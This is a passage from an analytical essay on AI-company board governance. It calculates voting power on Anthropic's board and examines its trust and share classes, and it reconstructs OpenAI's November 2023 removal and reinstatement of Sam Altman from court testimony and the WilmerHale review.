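| Investors with voting preferred shares | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

The seat has been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest. Anthropic had announced in April that the trust had appointed Narasimhan, so directors elected by the trust held a majority, four of the seven seats, for less than seven weeks.

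If the board's vote is tied, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks the tie. With six directors, a motion therefore passes if it has four votes, or if it has three and one of them is his. He is decisive when two or three of the other five vote yes, which is 20 of 32 cases. Another director is decisive in only eight:

- Amodei and exactly one of the other four vote yes (four cases).
- Amodei votes no and exactly three of the other four vote yes (four cases).

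The total is 20 + 5 × 8, or 60, so Amodei has 20/60 of the power and each of the others has 8/60.

| | Seven directors | Six directors and the tie-break |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei's share of voting power | 1/7 (14%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| Each other director's share | 1/7 (14%) | 2/15 (13%) |
| How often Amodei's vote is decisive | 31% | 63% |
| How often each other director's vote is decisive | 31% | 25% |

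One empty seat thus doubles how often the chief executive's vote decides the outcome, although nobody has given him any new authority.

The vacancy matters even more if directors vote in blocs. With every seat filled, the trust's four directors would outvote the other three and have all the power. With one seat empty, the same division produces a 3–3 tie, which the chief executive decides, so all the power moves to the other three. If Razavi votes independently of both the trust's three directors and the two Amodeis, any two of these three blocs can pass a motion, so each bloc, including Razavi alone, has a third of the power.

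No public evidence shows that Anthropic's directors vote in blocs. The trust's three directors have run very different companies, and they may disagree with one another as often as with the Amodeis. Even so, the trust has less protection than its right to elect a majority suggests. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before it takes certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust could then try to stop the transfer through its three directors, but they can't outvote the other three if those three also hold the tie-breaking vote.

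The tie-break does not apply when the chief executive has a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own dismissal. The vacancy would still help him if all six directors attended, because Delaware's default rule would then require four votes to dismiss him. The trust's three directors would need the vote of either Razavi or the chief executive's sister. If he left the room, three votes out of five would be enough. If the trust's fourth seat were filled, its directors could dismiss him without help even if he stayed.

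Earlier versions of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation required certain matters, listed in a confidential agreement, to have either the approval of the investors' director or the votes of 61% of the directors. The trust could elect at most four of the seven directors, or 57%, so its directors could not have settled those matters alone. The version that loops describes no longer contains this rule, but a separate, non-public agreement with investors may still give their director some powers.

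The figures above apply to the board of October 2026, and the trust may have filled the seat since then. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists no new director between October 26, when the company filed to go public, and November 10. On November 19, the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, described the trust's right to appoint four of the seven directors but mentioned neither a new director nor the tie-break. Loops expected Anthropic to amend its certificate again just before the listing, so the tie-break may have changed as well.

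The listing also gave the founders' votes control of the other three board seats, so the investors' director may no longer act independently of the founders. If the founders elected three directors who voted together, and the vacancy and the tie-break both remained, those three would win every vote on which the chief executive had no conflict of interest.

Management probably couldn't keep the seat empty by refusing to cooperate. Under Delaware's default rules, the remaining directors elected by a class of shares can fill a vacancy among that class's seats, and the trust can elect someone itself. The delay may only mean that a good candidate is hard to find. To keep its majority, the trust could reduce the problem by choosing a reserve candidate in advance, or Anthropic could suspend the tie-break while one of the trust's seats is empty.

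### Setting the agenda

Whoever decides the order of votes can sometimes decide the result. Suppose seven directors are choosing between releasing a model to everyone, releasing it to a few customers and holding it back. The directors fall into three groups.

| Directors | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Full release | Limited release | Hold back |
| Two | Limited release | Hold back | Full release |
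| Two | Hold back | Full release | Limited release |

The last two directors might dislike a limited release because it gives a few large customers an advantage and still lets a determined attacker get access.

Majorities prefer full release to limited release (5–2), limited release to holding back (5–2), and holding back to full release (4–3). Every option therefore loses to one of the others, a problem Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

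A chair who wants a full release can first ask the board to choose between a limited release and holding the model back. Limited release wins that vote, then loses to full release in the second. A chair who wants to hold the model back can first ask the board to choose between full and limited release. Full release wins, then loses to holding back. Each chair gets the result they want without changing anyone's mind. The directors can protect themselves by voting on all three pairs before they decide. If they find a cycle like this one, they at least know that the order of votes would determine the outcome.

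Most agenda control is simpler than this. Management can present the board with only one option, as it nearly always did in the Israeli board minutes that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read, or it can keep a question from the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required deferring to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Without such a rule, a board majority can vote on a release only if someone brings the question to the board.

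Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also chairs its board, according to the company's filing. KSL reports that Hastings is the lead independent director. At many companies, a lead independent director can add items to the agenda and call meetings without management. A rule that let any two directors put a safety question to a vote would give other directors the same protection.

### When several differences coincide

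Directors can differ in many ways without forming factions, but factions are more likely when several differences divide them into the same groups. In 1998 Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan called such a division a faultline, by analogy with geology. A group could split along it into subgroups whose members resemble one another. A faultline can stay inactive for years until an issue sets the subgroups against each other.

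Two boards can be equally diverse but have faultlines of very different strength. Suppose that on two boards of eight, half the directors own shares in the company, half have worked in AI and half joined before the current chief executive. On the first board, the same four directors have all three characteristics and the other four have none. Dividing the board into those two groups accounts for all the variation between directors, so the faultline is very strong. On the second board, each director has a different combination of characteristics. No division into two groups accounts for more than a third of the variation, so the faultline is weak.

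In 2011, Sherry Thatcher and Pankaj Patel combined the results of studies covering more than 4,000 teams. Teams with stronger demographic faultlines, based on characteristics such as sex, race and age, had more conflict, were less cohesive and performed worse. The effects were larger in laboratory experiments than in real organisations, where people have more time to get to know each other. Most of the teams were also unlike boards, since their members worked together far more often than directors do.

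Mathijs Van Peteghem, Liesbeth Bruynseels and Ann Gaeremynck studied company boards directly in 2018 and found that companies whose boards had stronger faultlines performed worse. They argued that friction between subgroups made the boards less effective. This is again only a correlation. An old dispute between a founding family and investors, for example, could both divide a company's board and reduce its profits.

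On Anthropic's board, the Amodeis are founders, executives and siblings, and the directors chosen by the trust are none of these. Dario Amodei is also the only director with a career in AI research, so a dispute over a technical risk could easily set management against everyone else. If the trust filled its vacant seat with an AI safety researcher, both sides would have technical expertise. The new director might still oppose management, but the other directors would be better able to tell whether a dispute was about evidence or loyalty.

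### How a board keeps a chief executive nobody wants

Factions can also do harm when neither side controls the board. *Deadlock on the Board* (Jason Donaldson, Nadya Malenko and Giorgia Piacentino, 2020) presents a model in which directors knowingly keep a policy, or a chief executive, that they all think is the worst available, because each decision becomes the starting point for the next.

In a simplified version, two directors, Ana and Ben, must agree on any change. They serve for two years, and both think the current chief executive is worth nothing to the company. This year they can hire Brown, whom both consider an improvement, though Ben values him more. Next year Allen will be available, whom Ana values more.

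| | Value per year to Ana | Value per year to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Current chief executive | 0 | 0 |
| Brown | 2 | 5 |
| Allen | 5 | 2 |

If they hire Brown now, Ben will refuse to replace him with Allen next year, so Ana will get 2 each year, or 4 in total. If she blocks Brown, she gets nothing this year, but next year Ben will accept Allen because the only alternative is to keep a chief executive he considers worthless. Ana then gets 5, so she blocks Brown even though she agrees he is better than the current chief executive. Together the two directors get 7 instead of the 14 they would have got by hiring Brown.

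Ana's decision depends on how likely she thinks Allen is to be available next year. If the chance is below 80%, she does better by accepting Brown. But if she expects to serve for four more years after this one, instead of one, she will block Brown whenever the chance is above 50%. Donaldson and colleagues likewise find that long terms can make deadlock worse, and so can board diversity if it means that directors want different things.

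A fixed-term appointment can break this deadlock. If Brown's contract ended after a year and either director could refuse to renew it, Ana would have no reason to block Brown, because she would get 2 this year and could still insist on Allen next year.

The same reasoning applies to new directors. A faction that expects a close vote next year on pausing development may reject an excellent safety researcher this year because of how the researcher would vote. Before November 2023, OpenAI's divided board reportedly couldn't agree on who should fill its empty seats.

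Donaldson and colleagues also find that a chief executive may benefit from directors who oppose him. If one faction wants a more cautious successor and another wants a more ambitious one, they may never agree, and he stays. An outsider who sees several critics on a board therefore can't assume that the chief executive is in danger. It would be more useful to know whether the critics could agree on a replacement.

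The model probably exaggerates the risk of deadlock for boards that decide by simple majority. With an odd number of directors and no absences, one side can outvote the other. Deadlock is a greater risk on boards with an even number of directors, or with rules that require more than a simple majority. This is a drawback of the higher threshold for dismissals that the earlier calculations supported, because if dismissal requires five votes out of seven, any three directors can keep the chief executive in place.

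### How quickly a faction can take over

A faction that has to win seats one at a time takes longer to capture a larger board. A faction is also less likely to hold a majority of a larger board by chance. If a fifth of the people a company might appoint share some aim, and the company ignores that aim when choosing directors, people who share it will form a majority on 5.8% of boards of five, 3.3% of boards of seven and 0.4% of boards of fifteen. But size gives little protection against someone who appoints all the directors at once.

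The method of choosing directors therefore matters more than their number.

| How members get their seats | What a faction must do to take over | How others can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Elections every year for all seats | Win one election | Win the next one |
| Staggered terms in three equal groups | Win two elections | Win two elections |
| Members choose their successors | Win a majority once, then choose like-minded people | Persuade the members, or go to a court or regulator |
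| An outside body appoints them | Win over the outside body | Win it back, or change who appoints |

According to KSL, Anthropic plans to stagger its directors' terms once most of the co-founders have left and their special voting share no longer exists. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. If a hostile investor won the first election, the other directors would have at least a year to respond. But it would also take longer to remove directors who were already under someone's control.

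Research on staggered boards is also divided. In 2005 Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that companies with staggered boards had lower market values. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe followed companies that changed their rules and reported in 2017 that adopting a staggered board did not generally reduce value. It was linked to higher value at companies that depended on innovation or on close ties with employees, customers or suppliers. AI companies fit that description, but both studies measured shareholder value, not safety. A staggered board protects the directors who already control it, so its effect on safety depends on whether they are careful.

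The LTBT chooses its own members. This keeps investors from replacing the trustees through an ordinary election, but it can also make a small majority permanent. Suppose five trustees are split into camps of three and two. They leave one at a time, at random, and the remaining trustees always choose a successor from whichever camp is then larger, tossing a coin if the camps are equal. On average, one camp gains a fourth seat after 2.5 departures. It can't lose control after that, and it will eventually hold all five seats. The camp that starts with three seats has a 70% chance of being the one that takes over.

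Short terms can help a faction take control faster. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers can re-evaluate them often. That makes it easier to replace a trustee who doesn't do the work. But if three of five trustees can refuse to reappoint the other two, they can also remove all opposition within a year. There is no sign that any trustee has lost a seat this way, and the trust agreement, which isn't public, may contain protections. Longer, non-renewable terms would remove the threat of being denied reappointment.

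Management also has some influence over who serves, because the trustees must consult it about new members and the founders helped select the first ones. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

If the trust decides by simple majority, three of its five members can choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, so a faction would need to win over fewer people on the trust than on the board. Trustees with no financial stake are less likely to join a faction for money, but they might join one over a shared political aim. With only four trustees in October 2026, two could produce a tie, and the public doesn't know how the trust resolves ties.

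### The case for organised dissent

One faction can also protect a board from control by another. Suppose management controls four of seven directors, and those four will approve any release. Under a simple majority, the other three can't stop a release. If a release needs five approvals, they can block it, but only if all three object.

In the earlier release example, each independent director objects to 70% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones. If the three vote separately, all of them object to an unsafe model only 34% of the time. They can do much better by agreeing on a common position before the meeting. The table again assumes that 5% of models are unsafe and that a missed danger does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm.

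| How the three independent directors vote | Unsafe models blocked | Safe models held back | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own judgment | 34% | 0.8% | 3.29 |
| All follow the majority of the three | 78% | 10% | 1.18 |
| All object if any one of them is worried | 97% | 49% | 0.60 |

Without a veto, the captured board would release everything, with an expected loss of 5. The three directors should therefore agree to object together whenever one of them is worried, even if the other two don't share the worry. On a board that nobody has captured, the same agreement would do harm, because if five approvals were needed, the board would hold back at least 49% of safe models.

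Allies also make it easier to speak up. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. When one other person gave the right answer, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often as when they stood alone. Board questions are harder than comparing lines, and the majority on a board may well be right. But a director is probably much more likely to raise a worry if they know that one colleague shares it.

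A minority without a veto can still gather evidence. Delaware law lets each director inspect the company's records for purposes related to the job, so three directors can divide up the test reports and compare what they find. They can also insist that the minutes record their objections, which makes it harder for the majority to say later that nobody warned them.

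## OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within a week he had returned, and three of the four had given up their seats. Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI and objected to its turn towards profit. Most of the people involved testified under oath in the case. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims weren't about Altman's removal, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about him.

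### From nine directors to six

At the start of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had nine members. Altman was also the company's chief executive, Greg Brockman its president and Ilya Sutskever its chief scientist. The other six were Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Reid Hoffman, an investor; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman.

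Hoffman and Zilis had left by the end of March. Hoffman wanted to avoid a conflict with his investments in AI start-ups. According to a text message shown at the trial, Altman told Zilis she had to go because Musk, the father of her children, was starting a rival AI effort. Hurd left in the summer to run for president. The remaining directors reportedly couldn't agree on replacements, much as the deadlock model predicts when each new director could tip later votes.

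The table shows how the departures changed the number of votes needed to remove Altman, assuming that a simple majority decided and every director voted. "The four" are Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley.

| Date | Directors | Votes needed | Could the four remove him alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 9 | 5 | No, they were one vote short |
| End of March | 7 | 4 | Yes, if all of them agreed |
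| From the summer | 6 | 4 | Yes, if all of them agreed |

The first two departures reduced the board to seven, which gave the four directors who removed Altman a majority. After Hurd left, removal still took four votes, so all four had to agree. If Hurd had stayed, his vote could have replaced one of theirs.

In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but hadn't thought it feasible. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". This is consistent with the board's makeup if he counted Altman, Brockman and the three members who left as friendly, since together they held five of the nine seats. Zilis sent Altman a supportive text on the day of his dismissal, so Altman may have lost a vote by telling her to leave.

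### The complaints about Altman

*Helen Toner, ex-OpenAI board member* quotes a 2024 podcast interview in which Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said that the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. She also said that Altman hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about safety processes. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she said again at the trial that directors routinely learned too little about major developments. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

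Two of these examples have plausible innocent explanations. Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to attract much attention, and developers had been able to use a similar model since March 2022. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had put the fund in Altman's name temporarily because that was quickest, and that he had no personal financial interest in it. The complaint about safety processes is more serious, but far fewer details about it are public. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* names the deployment of GPT-4 in India as one of the warning signs for the board.

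A dispute over Toner's seat brought the board closer to a vote on removing Altman. In October 2023 she published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and, as Sutskever remembers it, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director, and at one point he supported removing her or asking her to leave. The same report on the trial says Altman lied to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed.

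McCauley's position mattered because removing Toner would have required four of the six directors' votes. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all wanted Toner to go, McCauley would have been the fourth. But removing Toner would not by itself have protected Altman, because Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would then have been a majority of the five remaining directors. They would have been unable to remove him only if an ally of his had taken Toner's seat.

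Altman denies the central charge. He testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and attributed the conflict to misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

### A memo built on one person's evidence

Toner testified that Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns was a starting point for the removal. In Sutskever's account, the independent directors played a more active part. He said that they asked him for supporting screenshots after they had talked, and that the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying, undermining executives and setting them against one another. He sent it only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

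Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever repeated her account of why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Murati had heard it from another executive, and Sutskever didn't check with that executive. The memo suggested that directors speak to several other people, but Sutskever recalled no discussion of doing so. When asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

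The four directors relied mainly on one witness, so their judgments were highly correlated and their agreement added little evidence beyond her account. The memo did contain some direct evidence, such as messages between Altman and Brockman, and Sutskever reported from his own experience that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things.

Accounts of Murati's role also conflict. Toner said two executives had told the board in October that Altman was the wrong person to lead the company, and later reports identified them as Murati and Sutskever. Murati's lawyer denied in 2024 that she had approached the board to get Altman fired. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her trial testimony that Altman was "creating chaos" and would say opposite things to different people. She may have wanted the board to know about his behaviour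 without wanting it to dismiss him.

### Five days in November

The four directors told Murati of their decision on November 16 and announced it the next day. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman from the board but asked him to stay at the company. He quit in protest, according to Fortune (2023).

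Any one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman could have prevented it by voting no, because a 3–3 tie would have defeated the motion. Afterwards, only those four remained on the board, and reinstating him required three votes. When Sutskever changed his mind three days later, he therefore needed two of the other three directors to join him.

The four directors could remove Altman and Brockman from the board because OpenAI's parent was a nonprofit without shareholders, whose directors could remove one another. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, they could have dismissed the two men from their jobs but not from the board. With both still voting, Altman could have been brought back if two of the four directors changed their minds.

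On Saturday, November 18, the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He didn't know which side had approached the other. Anthropic's leaders raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

Murati pushed to reinstate Altman, so on November 19 the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Shear threatened to resign unless the directors provided evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 95% of OpenAI's employees asked for Altman's return, according to a later count by the new chair, Bret Taylor. In their letter, they threatened to move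 to Microsoft unless every director resigned. Sutskever signed it and said publicly that he regretted his part in the removal.

Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme situations in which she would be right, but thought this was "definitely" not one.

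By November 21 the directors had agreed to Altman's return. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

### What the WilmerHale review found

OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report.

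The review found that the old board had accurately stated its reasons in its announcement and had acted within its broad discretion. But it found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether removal was reasonable. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor as saying that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed.

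The summary attributes the removal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In a post that Fortune (2023) quotes, Toner agreed that the directors had not wanted to slow the company down. But she also said that Altman had misinformed them about safety processes, which seems to conflict with the summary. Both accounts can be true, because directors may think that a product is safe and still lose trust in a chief executive who describes its safety checks inaccurately. The dismissal is therefore good evidence of how a board handles doubts about a chief executive's reports on safety, though not of how it handles a dangerous model.

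Accounts also conflict on how quickly the board acted. OpenAI's 2023 announcement referred to a "deliberative review process", and Toner said the directors had considered dismissal for over a month. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process rushed. The directors seem to have spent weeks discussing whether to trust Altman but little time checking the evidence or preparing for what would happen after they removed him.

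Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, supervised the review. Both had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, so it would have been awkward for them to conclude that his return was a mistake. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but he also said he had been too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

### Whether more directors or more experience would have helped

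Four of the board's six members supported Altman's removal, a larger share than the five of nine that a full board would have needed. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* objected that four people could make such a decision and barely explain it. But if the board was simply too small, the removal should have passed with unusually little support.

A board of nine would probably have been less likely to remove Altman, mainly because of who the three departed directors were. If each had a 10% chance of siding with the four who voted to remove him, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one did so would be 27%. With a 30% chance each, it would be 66%. Sutskever's belief that removal wasn't feasible suggests that the lower figure is closer. Three new directors without ties to Altman might have voted very differently, so this estimate reflects the board's membership more than its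 size.

The number of people examining the evidence may have mattered more than the number of votes. Excluding Altman and Brockman left four directors, one of whom had written the memo. Any of the other three could have asked to hear from the people named in the memo, but a fifth or sixth reader would have made it more likely that someone would insist.

The directors' inexperience showed mostly in how they carried out the decision. They appointed an interim chief executive who then worked to bring Altman back. They had no persuasive explanation for removing Altman ready, even when speaking to the successor they chose next. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters", and that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. D'Angelo ran a company and had been Facebook's chief technology officer, but none of the four directors had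 run an organisation with OpenAI's mix of investors, partners and public attention.

More experienced directors would probably have hired outside investigators, taken signed statements and secured a successor's support before acting. It's less clear that they would have kept Altman. Taylor's board endorsed him unanimously after seeing WilmerHale's findings, but by then removing him would have risked a second crisis.

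### Whether private interests drove the vote

During Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyers explored whether Toner had a conflict of interest. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a funder once led by Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Together with the paper and the merger talks, this connection could suggest that Toner wanted to help a rival. D'Angelo's company also sold access to chatbots, some of which competed with ChatGPT.

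If either interest had driven the removal, one would expect signs of a plan to benefit from it. Sutskever said the Anthropic talks took place after the dismissal, and they collapsed over practical problems that a prepared plan would probably have addressed. D'Angelo helped negotiate Altman's return and stayed on the board. The independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI. Sutskever did own shares, and he voted to remove Altman even though this could have made them worth much less. He testified that he wasn't worried about this.

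Conflicts of interest had a clearer effect on the board's makeup. Hoffman and Zilis left because of them, which made a majority against Altman possible. If the board had promptly replaced both with directors who had no conflicts, six other directors would have judged Altman and Brockman in November instead of four.

### Poor information and a majority with no votes to spare

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever describe directors learning of important events late and relying on unofficial sources, as would be expected if management kept the board badly informed. Toner said in an interview that Altman was the board's main source of information and that directors had been trying to improve their processes before the crisis, according to *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks*, the blogger Mowshowitz's notes on the interview. Sutskever testified that he had little contact with Toner or McCauley in 2023 and that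 they attended some meetings remotely.

Almost any board would have faced this problem with Altman as chief executive, but a more assertive one could have reduced it earlier by requiring notice of every major launch and having the safety staff report to it directly. Either rule would also have made later disputes easier to resolve, because the directors could have pointed to a written requirement that Altman had broken.

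The directors say that they kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to fight back if he found out. This fear was reasonable because the removal needed all four of their votes. If Altman had been given a week to argue his case, and each of the four had a 10% chance of changing sides, there would have been only a 66% chance that all four held firm. With the same odds, six directors favouring removal on a board where four votes were enough would have had a 98% chance of keeping their majority. A board with a larger majority could therefore have heard Altman's answer first with less risk. Sutskever's reversal three days later suggests that the four directors were in real danger of losing a vote.

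The directors still gave little evidence for their decision once it was public, when secrecy was no longer a reason to withhold it. Mowshowitz points out that they had talked for weeks without a leak and could have used the time to prepare a clear statement. Legal advice, fear of retaliation against witnesses or doubts about the memo could all have kept them quiet, but the public testimony doesn't show which mattered most.

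### Whether any board could have held out

No shareholder could vote the directors out, and three of them could have blocked Altman's return indefinitely. They gave way because almost all the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered to hire them. On this view, even nine experienced directors with solid evidence would have had to choose between reinstating Altman and losing nearly all the company's staff.

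Many employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares could have failed if the company fell apart. Toner says employees heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's return or OpenAI's destruction, and many feared retaliation if they opposed him. Altman instead praised staff for standing firm for one another and the mission, in a message on his return that OpenAI published. Because employees could see which colleagues hadn't signed the letter, we can't tell from the signatures how many people signed out of loyalty, fear or financial interest.

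According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita saw the episode as evidence of how little corporate governance can do to make AI safe. Writing in Lawfare, Caputo drew the more hopeful lesson that overseers need better insulation from the pressure for profit. But OpenAI's independent directors already had no shares. The financial pressure on them came from employees and an investor, who wouldn't be affected by a rule about directors' own holdings.

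However, the board might have been able to resist the pressure early on. Shear asked for evidence before he sided with Altman, and Murati had her own criticisms of Altman. If the directors had won over either of them, employees would have had a leader to stay with. A detailed explanation on the first day might also have persuaded some staff before most of them signed the letter. A better-prepared board would have had a moderate chance of making the removal last, though it would probably have lost many employees. Once nearly everyone had signed, any board's chance was close to zero.

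### Right but badly carried out, or wrong

Mowshowitz thinks the directors were right to dismiss Altman but handled it badly. His strongest argument concerns Altman's alleged lie about McCauley. He regards dismissal as the only adequate response because a board can't supervise a chief executive who deceives directors to change its membership. He also thinks the lesser incidents together count against Altman, even if each has an innocent explanation.

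Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the board was wrong to dismiss Altman. According to Mowshowitz, Achiam considered the problems too minor to justify dismissal, but thought the directors meant well and that their choice was not unreasonable. Achiam added, and Mowshowitz agrees, that even a justified dismissal would have required a clear explanation to employees and others with a stake in the company.

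The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether Altman misled a director about McCauley. In 2024 the public had little more than Toner's word and anonymous accounts in the press. Since then McCauley has testified, and Murati has described similar behaviour towards executives, which makes the charge more credible. Some doubt remains because Altman denies it and no published document settles the matter. The evidence the four directors had in November 2023 clearly justified a formal inquiry. But it didn't clearly justify dismissing Altman before anyone had checked the memo or asked him about it, unless they were right that an inquiry would have failed as soon as he heard of it.

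### The new board

OpenAI rebuilt the board in stages, and most of the changes match a weakness that the crisis had exposed.

| Date | Change | Weakness it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Taylor, a former co-head of Salesforce, and Summers joined D'Angelo | Little experience of running large organisations |
| November 2023 | Microsoft got an observer without a vote | A major investor had almost no warning of the removal |
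| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined, and Altman returned | Too few directors, and little experience of law or of other boards |
| March 2024 | OpenAI created an anonymous hotline and new committees, and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy | Complaints reached directors through private messages, and they disputed what Altman had disclosed |
| June and August 2024 | Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter joined | The new board had no specialist in security or AI safety |

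The first change reduced the board to three voting members for more than three months, so any two could make a decision. The three supervised the review and recruited new directors. Of these, Desmond-Hellmann had led the Gates Foundation, Seligman had been Sony's top lawyer, and Simo ran Instacart, a grocery delivery company. But after Toner and Sutskever left, no director had comparable knowledge of AI safety until Kolter joined eight months later.

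By the end of 2024 the board again had nine members. Removing Altman would have taken five votes from the eight other directors, so he could have been removed even if three of them refused. In November 2023 a single refusal would have saved him. On paper, the new board could therefore have given him a hearing without risking its majority.

Whether the board would have used that freedom depends on how its members were chosen. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included vetting a new board with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. The directors chosen in that settlement then helped choose the rest. They may have been excellent judges of Altman's conduct, but he and an investor had influenced their selection.

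None of the changes reduced employees' power to reverse a dismissal by threatening to leave. The new directors could prepare for that threat by agreeing on a successor staff trusted and on how to present evidence of misconduct.

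## Who can overrule the board

A board's makeup matters only if its decisions stand. OpenAI's directors had full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but employees got the decision reversed within five days by threatening to leave. Controlling shareholders, founders, a nonprofit parent or a trust may be able to replace the directors. Employees, suppliers of computing power, governments and investors who lack the votes to replace directors can still pressure a board into reversing a decision.

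### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic is now a listed company. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. The buyers got very little say in how the company is run. The table gives the share classes as described in Anthropic's October filing and in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

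| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
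| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic amended the filing before the sale. The amendment added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

The single Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide, including who fills the board seats that the trust doesn't control. Issuing more stock can't dilute that majority, and the founders would still outvote someone who bought every Class A share. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote.

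If the founders can't reach a majority on how to vote, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Seven founders always produce a majority if they all vote yes or no, but six can tie, and the public shareholders would then decide. If only three founders remain, two of them could control every general vote. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

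The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust should grow more powerful as the founders leave. The filing also covers what happens if someone outside the trust obtains the share. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit.

### If the trust and the founders disagree

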